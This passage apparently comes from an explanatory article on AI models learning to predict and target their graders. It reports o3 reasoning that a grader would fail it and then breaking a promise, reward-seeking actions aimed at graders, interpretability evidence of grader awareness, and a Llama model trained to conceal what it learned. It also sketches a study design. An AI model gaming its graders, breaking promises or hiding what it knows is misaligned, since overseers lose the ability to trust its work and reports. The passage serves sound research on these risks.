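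The study covers a single training run of o3 and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on documents may have side effects. Later versions might also have remembered the documents better, but the researchers found that neither this nor several other explanations adequately accounted for the trend. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, as in Anthropic's experiment, the results show how strongly o3 acted on a belief about its grader but don't measure how accurate its own beliefs were.

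### Predicting a particular verdict

The reasoning that o3 writes before it answers sometimes includes predictions about a specific case, not just general beliefs. In one run of the promise experiment, the late version considered admitting that it could not finish the task. It predicted that the grader would run tests, the tests would fail, and the grader would therefore mark the answer as a failure. It then broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

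On tests meant to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of runs and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions therefore came with no written reasoning about a grader.

Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, which suggests that some of its reward had depended on information about the grader.

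Automated graders are much easier to predict than people. A set of tests normally gives the same program the same result every time, and a model that codes well can often work out whether its program will pass. A human evaluator's ratings are noisy and idiosyncratic, and they may depend on information the model doesn't have. A model's ability to predict test results is therefore only weak evidence that it could simulate the rater of the water-filter summaries.

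None of these experiments measured how well a trained model could predict a human evaluator's verdicts on new answers. To test this, researchers could train a model on the approval of people whose blind spots they had already measured, then have it estimate how likely each person was to approve each new answer. They would need to compare its predictions with those it made before training, because a language model has already learned a good deal about people. They would also need to compare them with those of a simple rule, such as "she picks the smoother summary", and with each person's verdicts on judging the same answers a second time.

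If the model predicted better than the rule, the researchers could test whether it used that knowledge by checking if it omitted conditions only where it predicted she would not notice. If it predicted no better, it might have learned nothing more about her, or it might be concealing what it had learned, as the Llama model did after being trained to do so.
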